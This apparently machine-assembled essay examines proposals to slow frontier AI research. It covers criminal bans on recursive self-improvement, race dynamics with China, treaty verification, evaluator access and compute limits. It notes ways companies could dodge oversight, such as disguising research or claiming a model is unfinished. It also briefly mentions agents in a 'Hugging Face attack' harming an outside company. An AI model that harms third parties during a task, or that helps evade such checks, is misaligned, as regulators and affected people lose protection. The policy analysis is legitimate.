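Because the penalty is prison, vague wording could lead a developer to withdraw an office assistant if it couldn't tell whether the product was legal, and firms would lose useful automation that posed no danger. Congress could fix much of this by banning specific abilities and naming the tests for them. Reason also reported that Casar now considers a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would leave most office agents unaffected and target the use of AI that could end the stage early.

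### Rivals who keep going

Every slowdown has to deal with companies and countries that don't join it. Martin describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Each company would accept a slower race if the others slowed down too, but each gains by going faster whatever the others do. Anthropic and OpenAI have also been preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's essay, which gives any chief executive a reason to say less about slowing down and to build more.

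Anthropic's record shows how strong the pressure is. Nathan Calvin, one of its critics, lists actions that include deals for $500 billion of compute and a new safety policy that drops Anthropic's earlier promises to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi contrasts these with costly choices in the other direction, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

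The usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is a rule that binds everyone, and Amodei says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. But *Creating an AI cartel* calls this approach a classic way of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on its competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that heavy rules will stifle new companies and threaten models that anyone can download. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but doesn't want the leader of the race to write it.

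These suspicions are good reasons to let public officials design the rules and to apply them only to the few companies near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, but they don't show that a slowdown is unnecessary. The agents in the Hugging Face attack harmed an outside company rather than OpenAI's customers, so customers can't be relied on to punish that kind of failure by leaving. The New Indian Express article also notes that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which is evidence against the suspicion that the company controls the government.

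China is a harder case because American law doesn't apply there. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but too little compute, and have stayed close partly by exploiting gaps in export controls and training their models on the outputs of American ones. Closing those gaps would lengthen the American lead, and the United States could use some of that time to work on safety. This approach is reasonable for a delay of months. Lifland thinks people need many years to learn how to align superintelligence, far longer than any American lead, so he would pause research now and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

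Tighter export controls might also make such an agreement harder to reach. The New Indian Express article describes a mathematical model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two powers. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it gets fewer chips. If that is right, showing Chinese officials the records of American incidents could do more to prevent a sprint than another hardware restriction. The United States can do both, but each new restriction makes its warnings look more like a tactic.

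### Checking an agreement between states

An agreement with China also has to be verifiable. In 1963, the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which were harder to detect. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, a later set of agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles, which satellites can count. Satellites can't detect self-improvement, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where an AI is answering users' questions.

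Governments can measure some of the inputs to AI research. Large data centres use a lot of power and need chips that very few factories can make, so inspectors could keep track of most of the world's AI compute. Some arms treaties let inspectors visit the other side's bases, and AI treaties could let them visit data centres. But counting chips only shows how much research a country could do, so inspectors would also need access to the data centres' records to learn how much it is doing.

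That access doesn't exist yet. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow automated AI research deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Governments could do this before they agree on any limit.

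### Lost cures and growth

Lengthening the stage could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If those cures arrive later than they could have, many people will die of illnesses that could already have been curable. His own father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Suppose, for illustration, that delaying superintelligence by a year would cause 10 million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of everybody dying by an eighth of a percentage point. Anyone who puts that risk at several per cent, and thinks a year of research could remove a modest part of it, should accept the delay. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax won't believe the delay could reduce the risk even by an eighth of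 a point.

Lengthening the stage would also probably delay new treatments less than it first appears. Companies could keep using existing models to look for drugs, and patients would still have to wait for clinical trials however fast AI research moved. Aguirre's tools could do much of the medical work without being autonomous.

Slowing AI development involves a similar trade-off for growth, and halting it suddenly could also cause a recession. Martin reports a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could make up as much as 2.5% of American output in 2027. A sudden halt might leave companies with half-built data centres and debts they couldn't repay. In a recession, firms would lay people off for reasons unrelated to automation. This is an argument for a gradual slowdown that lets companies use their data centres to serve customers, and it counts more against the bill's immediate pause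 than against a waiting period.

### Models that outsiders never see

A company could obey every rule about released products and still let a secret model do its research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Amodei's proposals cover internal training and use for this reason. But a waiting period starts when training ends. A company could avoid it by claiming that a model wasn't finished, or by releasing a series of small improvements that each fell below the threshold, and only someone inside the company could notice.

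So far, evaluators have less access than Amodei promised. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies aren't giving them as much access as employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Independence is a problem too. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government employs those supervisors. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture an obvious reason not to upset Anthropic.

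METR's assessment revealed an acceleration that Anthropic had understated in public, but much of the evidence stayed secret. KSL reports that Anthropic treats this assessment as separate from its embedded evaluators. Sam McCandlish thinks this makes the embedded evaluators even more necessary. A law could improve on the current arrangement by having the government choose and pay the evaluators, giving them records of how the company uses its compute, and letting them send secret findings to a regulator. Protecting employees who report violations would also help, because a large secret training project is hard to run without many people knowing.

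### The same agent can do both jobs

The remaining difficulty for every attempt to separate useful automation from the path to superintelligence is that both draw on many of the same skills. An agent that can write, test and fix an insurance company's software can do much of the same for an AI company's training code. A ban on agents that are good at AI research may therefore also cover the ones that are good at office work, but if governments permit office agents, developers have what they need to speed up AI research.

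The best reply is to regulate how people use a model and how much compute they use. The same agent could then be legal at a bank but restricted inside the company that made it. Amodei's waiting period works this way. So does a limit on the compute a company may use for AI research, which Lifland prefers to having officials judge whether each model is safe enough.

Suppose a developer uses 60% of its compute for customers and 40% for research, and a law cuts the research share to 10%. The company could then offer customers 50% more compute, so automation might become cheaper. The effect on research depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If AI has already raised research labour to ten times its original level, cutting research compute to a quarter reduces research input by half under the Cobb-Douglas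 formula, where the elasticity is 1, and by about two thirds at an elasticity of 0.7. A limit on research compute therefore gains the most time if Erdil and Barnett are right that compute is the bottleneck, and much less if AI researchers can easily manage with fewer experiments.

Companies would have good reasons to cheat by disguising research as work for a customer or by paying another firm to do it. Evaluators with access to the records could catch much of this, because someone has to read the results and use them to train the next model. But once anyone can download an agent that does AI research well, governments would have to watch every owner of a large cluster. The fewer chips such research needs, the more owners they would have to watch.
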